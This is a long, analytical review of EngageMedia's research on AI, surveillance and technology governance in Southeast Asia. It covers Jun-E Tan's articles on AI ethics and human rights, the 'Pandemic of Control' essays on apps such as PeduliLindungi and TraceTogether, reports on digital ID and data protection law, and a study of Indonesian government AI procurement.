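# EngageMedia's publications on AI, surveillance and technology governance in Southeast Asia

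## EngageMedia and its first work on AI, 2019–2021

EngageMedia is a non-profit organisation that works on digital rights, open-source technology and social-issue film in the Asia-Pacific. Since 2019 it has published research on what governments and companies in Southeast Asia do with artificial intelligence (AI) and surveillance technology, and on what protects the people affected. The region, which has eleven countries, buys most of its AI from China and the United States, and many of its governments restrict speech and political opposition.

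Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and due process, applied to digital technology. In a post for Human Rights Day 2020, Coconet, an online community of Southeast Asian digital rights activists, noted that the UN human rights office had said in 2012 and again in 2019 that human rights extend into digital space. Rights-based AI governance means rules for AI that start from those rights and from what people can do when someone violates them, rather than from growth targets or voluntary ethics principles. For example, a rights-based rule on facial recognition would specify which law allows the police to scan a crowd and where a wrongly identified person can complain, whereas an ethics code would set out principles for the developer, such as fairness and transparency. Tech solutionism is the habit of assuming that buying technology will solve a social or administrative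 problem.

### The organisation

EngageMedia began in 2005 as a plan for an open-source platform for social-issue films. Andrew Lowenthal co-founded it and was still executive director in December 2020, according to its blog. Phet Sayo has since taken over. The staff work from Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, Australia, Bangladesh, India and the Philippines.

EngageMedia gets at least part of its money from foundations. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, gave it US$200,000 in 2020, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *EngageMedia*. The Ford Foundation's *EngageMedia Collective, Inc* lists an earlier grant of US$50,000 for work with filmmakers, journalists and technologists. That grant ended in March 2019, before the AI articles began. Neither entry ties the money to AI research. EngageMedia puts advocacy first among its objectives, and its reports are best read as advocacy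 research because they assume that people's rights need defending and discuss how to defend them.

Much of EngageMedia's writing comes from outside its staff, through commissioned research and guest essays such as a ten-part series by activists on what it called a "pandemic of control". It also runs a podcast. In May 2023 it held the Digital Rights Asia-Pacific Assembly (DRAPAC), which the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) describes as a chance for activists to meet after two years of limited in-person gatherings. It held the assembly again in Kuala Lumpur in August 2025. Alongside its AI research, EngageMedia took part in a project called Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice. EngageMedia's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia*, says the aim was to bring testimony from underrepresented people into a field that had mostly lacked it,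 for policymakers and affected communities to use.

### AI and human rights: the first articles

EngageMedia's AI work began with Jun-E Tan, an independent researcher in Kuala Lumpur, who organised sessions on machine learning at Coconet II, a week-long camp for digital rights activists. The activists were worried about AI but wanted to understand it much better. Three articles followed between December 2019 and March 2020, and a Philippine newspaper, the Daily Guardian, republished two of them. EngageMedia also made a video and showed it at the Myanmar Digital Rights Forum to an audience from government, business and civil society. The overview post, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia*, gives the purpose as closing a knowledge gap among activists. The articles fit that purpose, as they gather and explain other people's findings.

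Tan began EngageMedia's *Human Rights Concerns on Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (2019) by explaining how machine learning goes wrong. A programmer gives the computer data and a procedure for learning from it, and the computer works out its own rules. Following researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she traced harm to biased training data, the values designers build in when they choose what to optimise, and unpredictable interactions between a system and its surroundings. She also cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said AI does well at perception, such as recognising faces or reading medical scans, but considered its use to predict social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious".

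Tan placed these issues, which are not peculiar to Southeast Asia, in the region's political setting. In 2018 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil liberties, assessed eight countries in the region and rated none of them "free" online. Activists there therefore have to contend with digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology and law to watch, censor or punish its population. This means a system can do harm even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

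Tan also reported an opposing concern from the 2017 Internet Governance Forum, where participants said that people in countries such as India and Malaysia had more to fear from being left out of datasets than from misuse of their data. Startups that train their systems on American and British data get results that fit local conditions badly. Representing a population better means collecting more data about it, a tension the article does not resolve. The region had little say in the matter, as a collection of 32 sets of AI principles that Tan consulted contained none from Southeast Asia.

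The next article, on economic, social and cultural rights, was the most hopeful of the three. Tan accepted that AI could improve healthcare, education, traffic and food security, but warned that biased data could worsen existing inequality. The March 2020 article, on AI as a weapon against civil and political rights, was much darker. It included a table that Tan had adapted from the AI Global Surveillance Index, which counts the countries around the world that use AI for surveillance (EngageMedia, 2020). The table covered Myanmar, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, and recorded their use of smart-city systems, facial recognition and "smart policing". Most of the region's countries used at least two of these. All seven bought the technology from Chinese companies, and some also bought from American ones.

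The table shows that governments had the equipment, but it is much weaker evidence of abuse. The index did not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance, and its count of 75 countries included many liberal democracies. Tan acknowledged this and argued for erring on the side of caution, given the region's record of harsh laws against dissenters. Her evidence on social media was stronger than she suggested. Freedom House had found programmes for monitoring social media, in use or in development, in 13 of 15 Asian countries, but did not specify which. Tan wrote that the odds were high for the eight Southeast Asian countries in the group. At most two of the 15 countries lacked a programme, so at least six of those eight must have had one.

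The same article covered political advertising and disinformation. In the 2019 Philippine midterm elections, campaigners paid Facebook to promote posts to voters in particular places, including posts attacking opponents. For Indonesia, Tan could cite only experts' warnings that campaigns might exploit voters' personal data. The article's one deepfake case from the region involved a Malaysian politician who said a sex video of him was a politically motivated fake. The case is evidence that deepfakes had given politicians a new way to deny allegations, but not that anyone in the region was yet using them to deceive voters.

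### Ethics guidelines or law

By the time Tan wrote a second series for EngageMedia, companies and governments usually responded to such worries by publishing ethics guidelines. In *A critical view of AI ethics*, she reviewed academic studies of these guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had collected 84 of them. No principle appeared in every document, though transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were the most common. The only document from Southeast Asia was a discussion paper by Singapore's data protection commission.

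Tan complained that the guidelines offer narrow fixes. She drew on Thilo Hagendorff, who had analysed 22 guidelines and found that the principles that recur are the ones engineers can most easily express in mathematics and build into a product. Hardly any of the 22 dealt with political abuse of AI, democratic control over it, or its hidden social and ecological harms. Daniel Greene and colleagues, who studied seven public statements of principle, suggested a reason. The drafters assumed that AI was coming and that experts would design it, so they considered only how to build it better. They did not consider whether to build a given system at all, which is the most important question for someone worried about a police force buying facial recognition.

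She then asked whether these narrow principles change what anyone does. EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice* charges that guidelines serve as "window dressing". Tan borrowed a list of abuses from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A company can pick whichever principles fit what it already does (ethics shopping), point to its principles to argue against regulation (ethics lobbying), or move work that would be unacceptable at home to a country with weaker rules (ethics dumping). It can also make less effort to behave well where it expects less benefit from doing so. Tan's regional example of this was the Philippine contractors who moderate content for Facebook and YouTube under poor conditions. She wrote that she had found no obvious case of ethics dumping, though she thought Malaysia's weak data protection made one conceivable.

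Andrew McNamara and colleagues surveyed 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to see whether the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics influenced their decisions, and found almost no effect. Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, most of whom said they followed their company's code but could not recall its wording. Their limits came from the law, the client, and the time and money available.

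On this evidence, I would not expect a code to change much by itself, but Tan's argument has gaps. The survey tested a general code for computing professionals, not one for AI, and Tan herself said that most of the studies come from Western countries. Her larger claim, that guidelines take the place of law, rests mainly on an account by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT Media Lab researcher, of how the American technology industry used academic ethics to fend off regulation. She gave no example of a Southeast Asian bill that a guideline had delayed or weakened. Her two findings are also slightly in tension. If developers ignore guidelines and obey the law, a useless guideline does harm only if legislators mistake it for protection, so she needed to study legislatures.

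In EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI*, Tan followed Floridi in conceding that self-regulation is useful where legislation does not exist, where a law needs ethical interpretation, or where something is legal but still wrong, such as the treatment of gig workers. The best case for voluntary guidance starts from this concession. Lundgren (2023) went further in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, arguing that Luke Munn's criticism of such guidelines as useless was mostly unfair and that Munn's own proposal already appeared in various guidelines. In Southeast Asia, guidelines have the further advantage of speed, since passing a statute and building an agency to enforce it takes years, while a ministry can copy a guideline into a contract straight away. More law also does not always mean more protection there, because the region's governments, by Tan's own account, use harsh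 laws against dissenters.

But a voluntary code does not restrain such a government either, and it gives an injured person no means of redress. Tan argued that guidelines would limit harm only if regulation or technical standards supplemented them, and a defender of guidelines could accept that. It remains in dispute whether guidelines help bring about law or delay it.

The region's AI rules have developed since 2021, at first through guidance. In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a guide to AI governance and ethics, which it describes as "business-friendly" (ASEAN 2024). Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* (2025) credits the region's countries with important strides in AI policy and a pragmatic approach to safety. In 2026 the economist Kristina Fong described significant efforts to set guardrails on the design, deployment and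 use of AI, in a paper summarised in NYSEAN's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*.

In the last article of the series, Tan looked for ethical traditions that might work better than lists of principles. One was Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that a person is a person through other persons. Sabelo Mhlambi had used it to criticise automated decision systems that exclude marginalised communities from their design or concentrate data in a few hands, even when those systems count as fair and transparent. Another was Confucian ethics, which treats right conduct as a continuing negotiation among people with duties to one another. Tan left open how Southeast Asia's own indigenous traditions might apply, and offered no procedure that a regulator could use.

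### The report of December 2021

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Southeast Asia*, which Tan wrote for EngageMedia, moved from criticism to what activists could do. According to EngageMedia's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia*, the research question was how civil society can take part in governing AI, or intervene in other ways, to keep it safe and secure. Tan interviewed AI experts and academics who worked on governance, human rights and technology. Such interviews are useful for learning how informed people reason about a problem, but they cannot show how common a harm is. The articles Tan drew from them attribute views to "some" experts or to one respondent, without names or counts.

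The fullest press account is EngageMedia's own article in The Jakarta Post, *Rules for AI use needed in Southeast Asia’s smart cities* (2022). Tan found that the region's governments differed greatly in how ready they were to use AI in public services. Indonesia and Singapore had included smart cities in their national AI strategies, and the article names the same seven countries as the 2020 table as users of two or more kinds of surveillance technology. But it also lists weaknesses: unequal access to technology, low digital literacy, a lack of adequate laws on AI, and institutions too weak to enforce existing laws. Some of the supporting evidence concerns surveillance in general rather than AI. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had concluded in 2020 that the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were likely clients of Circles, a company whose products let them snoop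 on calls, texts and phone locations. That conclusion is relevant to how far those governments should be trusted with AI.

Tan then turned to tech solutionism. She wanted policymakers to ask first whether a technology's intended users need or want it, and then to specify what it is for and how they will use it in a particular place. Governments that skip this step deploy AI against social problems with little or no evidence that it works. Tan made the same case in a video blog, "Why AI alone cannot 'cure' societal problems". Her position, that the buyer bears the burden of proof, is modest and compatible with the benefits she had listed in 2020.

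The interviews also covered dependence on foreign technology, a subject Tan developed in two articles on geopolitics. In EngageMedia's *Geopolitics of AI*, she argued that neither China nor the United States is a safe default supplier. China had put an estimated US$79 billion into its Digital Silk Road by 2019. It sells networks, data centres and smart-city systems in bundles that tie customers to an environment shaped by the Chinese state. The United States had collected emails, chats and photos from large technology companies through PRISM, a programme Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. American platforms also profit from watching their users and predicting what they will do.

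According to EngageMedia's *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?*, the experts mostly did not call this digital colonialism. Some of them said that data would be exploited with or without foreign companies, because the region's data protection laws were weak or missing and local firms could do the same harm. One respondent opposed forcing companies to keep data inside the country, arguing that more local control is not the same as better control and that individuals or communities should own their data. The respondents disagreed with the colonialism literature partly because they used the term differently. Tan explained in a note that they took "colonisation" to mean one country imposing on another, whereas the scholars she cited were writing about vulnerable populations wherever they live. Under either meaning, a country needs its own data protection law, whoever sells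 it the technology.

Tan thought the region had some leverage. A case study of the Chinese company Alibaba in Malaysia had found real economic benefits, and the region's largest 5G suppliers included the European companies Nokia and Ericsson as well as Huawei and ZTE. In the short term, she wrote, governments might use the rivalry between China and the United States to bargain for better terms. In the longer term, separate Chinese and American standards would weaken the international rule-making on which smaller countries depend. Events in 2026 suggest that governments' leverage is shrinking, since they lose it if they have to choose one supplier. The United States wants the region to join Pax Silica, its project for an AI supply chain without China, and China wants it to join a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia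 over their AI blocs* (2026). Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes a draft American letter warning Pax Silica's partners against belonging to both.

The report proposed work that civil society groups could do without writing software. They can identify risks that officials and vendors miss, as well as social problems that AI might help with. They can also teach people enough about the technology to object to it. In EngageMedia's podcast on the report, Tan advised groups to join larger national and regional coalitions to reach policymakers, and to collect people's experiences of AI in the region. She also urged governments to use the legal mechanisms they already had; the episode notes cite Singapore's admission in 2021 that police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations. In EngageMedia's *Video Blog*, she encouraged activists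 to get involved when their governments buy AI, whether the seller is American or Chinese.

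## Pandemic surveillance and data protection law, 2022–2024

During the pandemic, governments in Southeast Asia used phone apps to decide who could enter a market or a train station. In 2022 EngageMedia and a partner organisation, CommonEdge, began publishing essays about this under the title "Pandemic of Control". The first ten came out between April and August 2022. Three are about Indonesia, two about India, and one each about Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Australia, so four of the ten concern Southeast Asia. EngageMedia announced six more in *‘Pandemic of Control’ now available in digital reader formats*, on Cambodia, Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia, Myanmar and Singapore. The series page, *Pandemic of Control*, lists only three of these, on the Philippines, Singapore and Myanmar. They appeared in June and July 2023 and deal with surveillance that outlasted the emergency.

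The essays in the "Pandemic of Control" series are about digital authoritarianism, and little of the technology they discuss is AI. *Introducing the 'Pandemic of Control' series* (Lowenthal, 2022) accused governments of using the virus to extend surveillance, and citizens, including progressives, of sacrificing civil liberties to a top-down "trust the experts" model. Lowenthal and his co-author, Sam de Silva of CommonEdge, had asked contributors to respond to growing digital authoritarianism, so the essays illustrate the editors' existing view more than they test it.

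### Indonesia's PeduliLindungi app

PeduliLindungi ("care" and "protect" in Indonesian) began as the Indonesian government's contact-tracing app and later became a pass for public places. Siti Rochmah Desyana, who then worked for an Indonesian NGO forum, described it in EngageMedia's *PeduliLindungi*. Visitors scanned a QR code at the entrance, and the app logged their legal name, ID number, location, length of stay and susceptibility to COVID-19. People needed the app, or a vaccine certificate from the same system, to use stations, markets, hospitals and offices. The app had more than 50 million downloads, and 15 other consumer apps included it.

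EngageMedia's anonymously written *Risking health for mobility* (2022) describes the four colours the app assigned to users. Green users were fully vaccinated and could enter public areas, while yellow users had received one dose and could enter after further checks. Red users were unvaccinated or had met an infected person, and could not enter. Black marked infected people and their close contacts.

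The writer has rheumatoid arthritis and had put off vaccination for fear of how it would affect the disease. While unvaccinated, the writer needed a doctor's note for each work trip by public transport, and also needed PCR tests, which only distant laboratories and hospitals offered. Tests to check whether the vaccine was safe for someone with a weakened immune system could cost more than half the monthly minimum wage in Yogyakarta, where the writer lives. Desyana added that some unvaccinated people had reported difficulty getting medical treatment. Neither essay includes the number of people the system shut out.

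The app's security was poor. Anyone who knew a person's name, ID number, birth date and vaccination details could download that person's certificate, and in September 2021 President Joko Widodo's own certificate leaked online. The privacy policy disclaimed liability for unauthorised access, and the government never published its initial security audit. These facts support Desyana's complaint that users had to hand over their data with little recourse if it leaked, but they do not show that anyone broke into PeduliLindungi itself. Investigators traced the president's details to a separate Ministry of Health app, and the other leak she discussed, which affected 1.3 million people, came from a health-alert app that the government called old and separate.

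In *A COVID-19 power grab*, Juniarto (2022) treated the PeduliLindungi app as one part of a wider turn against dissent. Damar Juniarto, who at the time headed SAFEnet, a regional group that defends online expression, cited a 2020 report by Citizen Lab. It found that the app collected hardware and network addresses unnecessary for contact tracing and sent phones' locations to the developers' servers. In April 2020 the police headquarters ordered officers to act against people who spread hoaxes about the pandemic or insulted the president, and Amnesty International reported at least 57 arrests for "false news". A new "virtual police" unit sent warnings to 89 social media accounts in February and March 2021. SAFEnet recorded 147 digital attacks in 2020, nearly all related to critics of government policy, and 193 in 2021.

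The arrests and warnings support Juniarto's argument well because they are acts of the state. The attacks support it less, since he could not say who carried them out. He also borrowed a definition of digital authoritarianism that covers only authoritarian regimes, but Indonesia was rated a "flawed democracy" in the democracy index he cited and rose from 64th to 52nd place in 2021. He documented repression by an elected government, which the broader definition used here covers. The app is now SatuSehat, a platform for exchanging health records, according to Wikipedia's *PeduliLindungi*.

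### Vietnam's Zalo Connect and Singapore's TraceTogether

In August 2021 a strict lockdown in Ho Chi Minh City closed the wet markets and street stalls where poor people bought their food. VNG, a Vietnamese technology company, worked with a state technology centre to add a feature called Zalo Connect to its messaging app, Zalo. People in need posted requests, which appeared on a map as orange dots and turned green once a donor had helped. All Zalo users could see the requests, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. Requests for food made up 92% of the total, and Zalo Connect reported 85,000 matches in its first two weeks.

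In *Vietnam's Zalo Connect*, Trang Le (2022), a doctoral student in Australia, called this a form of digital authoritarianism. She reasoned that donors who cannot visit want proof, so people in need feel they must publish their illnesses and bereavements to win sympathy. The platform did not limit what they disclosed or provide for deleting it. Her evidence is thin. She quoted one request, from a widow with a sick child, and described a new mother who, on a different platform, sent her hospital records without being asked. She reported no case of officials using the data to watch or punish anyone, so I would keep her criticism of the design but not the label "digital authoritarianism". VNG could have hidden personal details from everyone except the matched donor and deleted them after the lockdown, probably without losing many matches.

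Singapore is a clearer case because the state did reuse the data. Its TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and the government said the data would be used only for health purposes. According to EngageMedia's podcast notes, the government admitted in January 2021 that the police also had access, and a public backlash led it to limit their use of the data to serious crimes. The notes also quote the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, on the tension between individual privacy and the need to work together as a society.

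In *Singapore under the Pandemic* (2023), James Gomez, a director of the Asia Centre, a research institute, claimed that the pandemic led Singaporeans to accept surveillance. He relied on opinion polls. In a May 2020 poll, 49.2% of respondents strongly agreed with using phone data to track people without their consent during the lockdown. Later polls found more support for making TraceTogether compulsory and a willingness to keep using it as infections fell.

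These polls used different questions, so they do not establish a trend, and the first suggests that many people accepted tracking before the app could have changed their views. Gomez also wrote that Singaporeans censor themselves. If so, their answers to pollsters may not reflect what they think. The public was not entirely passive, and its anger led the government to narrow police access. In February 2023 the government let people delete the app.

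### The Philippines and Myanmar

The Philippine essay, by Ronalyn Olea, editor of the news site Bulatlat, is more about speech laws than technology. In April 2020 the police arrested 32 people for spreading "fake news", including a teacher who had posted that people in her city were going hungry. The emergency law with a "fake news" clause lapsed that June, but a senator later proposed adding a similar offence to the cybercrime law. The 2020 Anti-Terror Act lets a government council designate people and groups as terrorists. In June 2022 the telecommunications regulator ordered internet providers to block 27 websites, citing alleged terrorist links. One was Bulatlat, which the council had not designated as terrorist.

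Olea's conclusion that pandemic measures had become permanent is only partly right. The police charged the 32 under the penal code and the cybercrime law, both older than the pandemic, and the Anti-Terror Act was never a health measure. Congress passed the Act during a lockdown, which may have weakened opposition to it, but Olea offered no evidence that it did.

EngageMedia's essay on Myanmar, *Surveillance regime and threats to privacy*, describes the worst harm. It was written by a journalist who fled the country and uses the name Mi-Kun. During the pandemic almost everyone began to pay with phone apps. After the military seized power in February 2021, people used the same apps to send money to the resistance, and the junta ordered banks and payment companies to record who sent and received it. Radio Free Asia reported that more than 700 mobile accounts had been closed over alleged funding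 of anti-junta forces. One man went into hiding when his name appeared on a pro-junta Telegram channel. People convicted of financing terrorism face at least ten years in prison. In September 2022 the junta also told people to register their SIM cards with their national ID or risk losing their numbers.

Mi-Kun also reported security flaws in Myanmar's COVID-19 travel pass, but no case of the junta using its data. The pandemic did move payments onto phones, where they left records that a later, more dangerous government could demand. The Cybersecurity Law of 2025 has made this easier. According to Human Rights Myanmar, it requires platforms to keep users' names, browsing logs and locations for at least three years and lets the military demand them without a judge's approval.

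### The public-health case

A fair assessment of these tools must also consider their purpose. Contact tracing aims to find people exposed to an infected person before they infect others, and a phone can record contact with strangers whom that person couldn't name. Entry rules keep people who are likely to be infectious out of crowded rooms and encourage vaccination. Singapore's government argued that TraceTogether would reduce health workers' workload, and its health experts considered the app less intrusive than those in Taiwan and South Korea.

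It is harder to say how well the apps did this. *The PeduliLindungi Application and Twitter User Sentiments*, by Kurniawan and Rachmawati, measures what Twitter users thought of the app, so it cannot show whether the app reduced infections. The essays do not show this either. The anonymous Indonesian writer asserted, without citing a study, that vaccines and vaccine passports had plainly failed to stop infection. Even if they did fail, vaccination also protects against severe illness, so a rule that persuaded people to get vaccinated could save lives without slowing the virus. The writer's own story suggests that the rule did persuade people, since the travel restrictions eventually led the writer to accept a vaccine without first having the recommended tests. Zalo Connect has the best documented benefit of any tool in the series, but it helped people get food and did not trace infections.

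Lowenthal's charge that citizens gave up their liberties too readily fits these countries poorly. An Indonesian who had to scan a code to reach a hospital had no real choice, and people in Myanmar could not have foreseen the coup when they opened mobile accounts. Polls in Singapore come closest to supporting him, but agreeing to tracking in an epidemic can be a reasonable trade if the government keeps to its terms. The essays make a stronger case against governments, which collected more data than they needed and did not bind themselves to limits on its use. That criticism is compatible with believing that the apps saved lives.

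### The digital identity report of 2023

EngageMedia next studied national identity systems, which, unlike the pandemic apps, are permanent. Its *Regional Report South and Southeast Asia* (2023) draws on case studies by local groups in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, the Maldives, Nepal, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Shruti Trikanad, an independent researcher, was the lead writer, and USAID, the American aid agency, funded the report through the Greater Internet Freedom project. The case studies cover each system's purpose and whether it was succeeding, the law that governed it, and lessons from other developing countries' experience.

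The Philippines already had a fully working biometric ID, while the other countries were adding biometrics to older systems or planning to replace them. Only Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka had a comprehensive data protection law. Trikanad also found little public information about how governments share ID data with private companies. The other problems were about exclusion. Members of the Ahmadiyah religious minority in West Java complained that a local government would not give them ID cards unless they renounced their faith. In Nepal the ID requires proof of citizenship, which women are much less likely to hold than men. Biometric cards make the consequences of such discrimination worse when banks, clinics and polling stations all ask for them, though they do not cause it.

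The report puts the World Bank's finance for identification in six of the countries at about US$2.7 trillion between 2011 and 2022, which must be a mistake because it is roughly twice Indonesia's annual economic output. The findings on exclusion do not depend on this figure and remain current. Nationality For All's *Digital ID Overview*, which covers systems launched as late as January 2026, found little evidence that Southeast Asian governments had systematically consulted experts on discrimination or statelessness when designing them.

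### Can data protection law contain AI?

In *Beyond the Hype*, EngageMedia's next study under the same project, Chandana, Zaman and Rosadi (2024) examined whether data protection laws could deal with the risks of AI. They reviewed the laws of Indonesia, the Philippines, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka, and their findings also mention Cambodia. The review draws on statutes, bills, national AI strategies and existing research, so it covers the protection the law offers on paper but not how often people receive it. They labelled the study "Draft Zero" and asked experts for corrections. It still had that label when LIRNEasia, one of the researchers' institutes, announced it in *Beyond the Hype* (2026).

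The review has four main findings:

- **Missing laws.** Cambodia, Nepal and Bangladesh had no comprehensive data protection law and relied on a mixture of older rules.
- **Vague exceptions to consent.** Bangladesh's bill let the government process data without consent for "national security" or "public interest" and defined neither. Cambodia's draft made an exception for a data controller's "legitimate interest", which a ministry would determine.
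- **Weak redress.** People had some rights on paper, but often no clear way to get a remedy, above all when a government agency had misused their data.
- **Regulators of uneven independence.** In Bangladesh the government would appoint the whole board that was supposed to oversee it.

The second and third findings do not apply well to the Philippines. The summary lists it as a country with vague exceptions, but the Philippine chapter identifies none. The same chapter reports that Philippine law punishes public officers more severely than other offenders, the opposite of the gap found in Indonesia.

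The review is most useful on why consent works poorly for machine learning. Consent assumes that people know what data an organisation will collect and how it will use it. But a machine learning system finds patterns that even its developers did not expect, often by combining datasets, and can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. People cannot give informed consent to inferences that nobody can foresee. They also agree because they need the service. According to The Hanoi Times, Zalo has since given its users 45 days to accept terms that let VNG's companies share their ID details and location data, or risk losing their accounts. VietNamNet called such consent coercive because small businesses and government offices depend on the app.

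A law can try to make up for this by giving people rights after the system has made a decision. Article 10(1) of Indonesia's Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection (the PDP Law) lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if these have legal consequences or affect them significantly. Suppose a woman lets a lender read her phone data, and its model refuses her a loan because of a pattern in when she tops up her credit. Her consent did not protect her, because she could not have guessed that the pattern mattered. She can object under Article 10(1), but she first has to find out that a model made the decision. The lender may also answer that an employee approved the refusal, so it was not "solely" automated. Even if she overcomes both obstacles, the law does not make clear what remedy she is due, which is the reviewers' main complaint about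 the article.

The other countries offered different protection, as Chandana and colleagues found in September 2024:

| Country | Main law | Rights over automated decisions | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | PDP Law, 2022 | To object to solely automated decisions | Required by law but not yet created |
| Philippines | Data Privacy Act, 2012 | To be told in advance, and to object in limited circumstances | National Privacy Commission |
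| Sri Lanka | Personal Data Protection Act, 2022 | To ask for a review | Authority still preparing to operate |
| Nepal | No unified law | None | None named |
| Bangladesh | Bill only | No specific provision | Proposed board, appointed by the government |

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further than any of these by prohibiting such decisions outside three exceptions and giving people a right to have a human intervene. But most data protection laws do not mention algorithmic bias, and a strict rule against collecting unnecessary data can make bias harder to find, because an auditor needs to know which people are women to check whether a system treats women worse.

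The reviewers wanted regulators to explain how existing law applies to AI, and offered Singapore as a model because its data protection commission had done so. This is an odd choice for a rights organisation, because the reviewers also cited a ranking that puts Singapore among the weaker countries for data protection, and warned that companies there can set their own standard for when a "legitimate interest" removes the need for consent. Singapore's act also does not bind public agencies, so it would not have stopped the police from accessing TraceTogether data.

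### What had changed by late 2026

The review's most serious criticism of Indonesia was that the country had no data protection agency. The PDP Law required one, and the ministry had spoken of creating it by mid-2024. According to the review, without an agency, nobody had publicly investigated or answered for the PeduliLindungi leak or the 2024 attack on the National Data Centre. The law took full effect in October 2024.

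Two years later the agency still did not exist, though it was close to being set up. In July 2026 the government was finalising an independent authority, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026). Government Regulation 33/2026 then gave businesses the detailed rules they had long wanted, but Juwita's *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) reported that enforcement had to wait for the president to approve the authority. On 4 November the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) said the draft presidential regulation creating the agency was final and with the president, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). Komdigi can act in the meantime, as it did when it suspended the iris-scanning service WorldApp, but a ministry is poorly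 placed to investigate the rest of the government.

That matters more now because in October 2026 the House of Representatives passed a law to connect the databases of ministries and regional administrations in one national system, as Tanamal (2026) reported in *House passes Satu Data law to unify government data*. Indonesia approved linking its citizens' records before it had a regulator to oversee the process. The agency's independence is also uncertain. Chandana and colleagues recommended selecting its members on merit and keeping its budget and administration separate from the presidency, but the president is to create the agency by regulation.

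Cambodia has published a draft of its first comprehensive data protection law, which would take full effect after a two-year transition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Seven other ASEAN members already have such laws.

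## What the Indonesian government bought as AI, 2021–2024

Tan had urged activists to get involved when their governments buy AI. In August 2025 EngageMedia published *Tracing the Indonesian Government's AI Technology Procurement Track from 2021 to 2024*, in which Wana Alamsyah and Rizky Razmawardhana used public procurement records to add up the government's AI spending, then judged how well the government had planned it. They presented the results at that month's DRAPAC assembly, on a panel with Tan.

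The policy behind the spending is Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 (Stranas KA), published in August 2020. Its four focus areas are AI ethics and policy, training skilled people, data and infrastructure, and research and innovation in industry. Its roadmap for 2020–2024 included the PDP Law and a national AI supercomputer centre. A ministerial circular on AI ethics followed in 2023, and at the end of 2025 Komdigi was still working on a presidential regulation on AI, according to EngageMedia's *Pemantauan Media 2025* (2025).

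### How the researchers counted

Indonesian agencies list their planned purchases, called packages, in a public database named SiRUP. Alamsyah and Razmawardhana searched it for 28 keywords, which they collected by a snowball method, using early results to find further search terms. They then used the procurement agency's monitoring application to see which packages had ended in a completed contract. They counted only packages that ministries and state institutions bought through tender, direct procurement (for small purchases) or direct appointment of a supplier.

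The keywords include "machine learning" and "face recognition", but also "cloud computing", "big data", "supercomputer" and "Pusat Data Nasional", the national data centre. A ministry that rents server space for its website can therefore count as a buyer of AI. "Intelligence" is also a keyword by itself, so ordinary business intelligence software could match. Komdigi spent 945.88 billion rupiah on cloud services for the national data centre, a fifth of the study's total for the whole government. The researchers treated such purchases as infrastructure for AI, but a data centre can store health records and host websites without any AI.

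The method also leaves out e-purchasing, in which an agency orders from an online catalogue, and purchases by local governments, which buy many of the smart-city systems Tan had written about. It also misses cameras with built-in facial recognition if the agency calls the package "CCTV". The researchers explained that the government published too little about other purchasing methods. They promised to return to this gap in their discussion, but did not. Readers cannot tell from the study whether its total is too high or too low.

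Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's Nemesis AI watchdog cries wolf* describes a more recent project using the same database, an AI tool that scans SiRUP for suspicious purchases. It flagged a 22 billion rupiah cleaning contract for a mosque in West Java, which turned out to cover the management of a large complex. The tool had data only on planned purchases, whereas Alamsyah and Razmawardhana checked which purchases had gone ahead, but they too had to work with poor descriptions. Indonesia's commitments under the Open Government Partnership describe its procurement data as often highly technical, non-standardised and hard for the public to understand.

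### The results

The government planned 264 packages and completed 199, worth 4.71 trillion rupiah, or about US$284 million at the researchers' exchange rate. It did not carry out the other 65 (24.6%). Spending rose every year. The study's summary wrongly describes all 264 as awarded and the 65 as cancelled contracts, and EngageMedia repeated the mistake when it announced the study.

Goods accounted for 1.87 trillion rupiah and "other services", such as cloud rental, for 1.53 trillion. Consultancy came to only 62 billion, or 1.3% of the total. The six largest buyers were:

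| Buyer | Completed packages | Contract value (billion rupiah) |
|---|---|---|
| National Police | 39 | 1,240 |
| Komdigi | 25 | 1,070 |
| Attorney General's Office | 4 | 473 |
| Ministry of Finance | 11 | 126 |
| Ministry of Manpower | 17 | 119 |
| Ministry of Health | 7 | 117 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the total of 4.71 trillion rupiah. The ten largest buyers spent 3.39 trillion between them, and the tenth spent 42 billion. No other institution could have spent more than the tenth, so at least 32 others would have had to buy AI to reach the total, with only 58 packages between them. The three types of purchase add up to 3.46 trillion. Construction, the fourth type in Indonesian procurement law, could account for the missing 1.25 trillion, but a true total of about 3.5 trillion would fit the list of buyers better.

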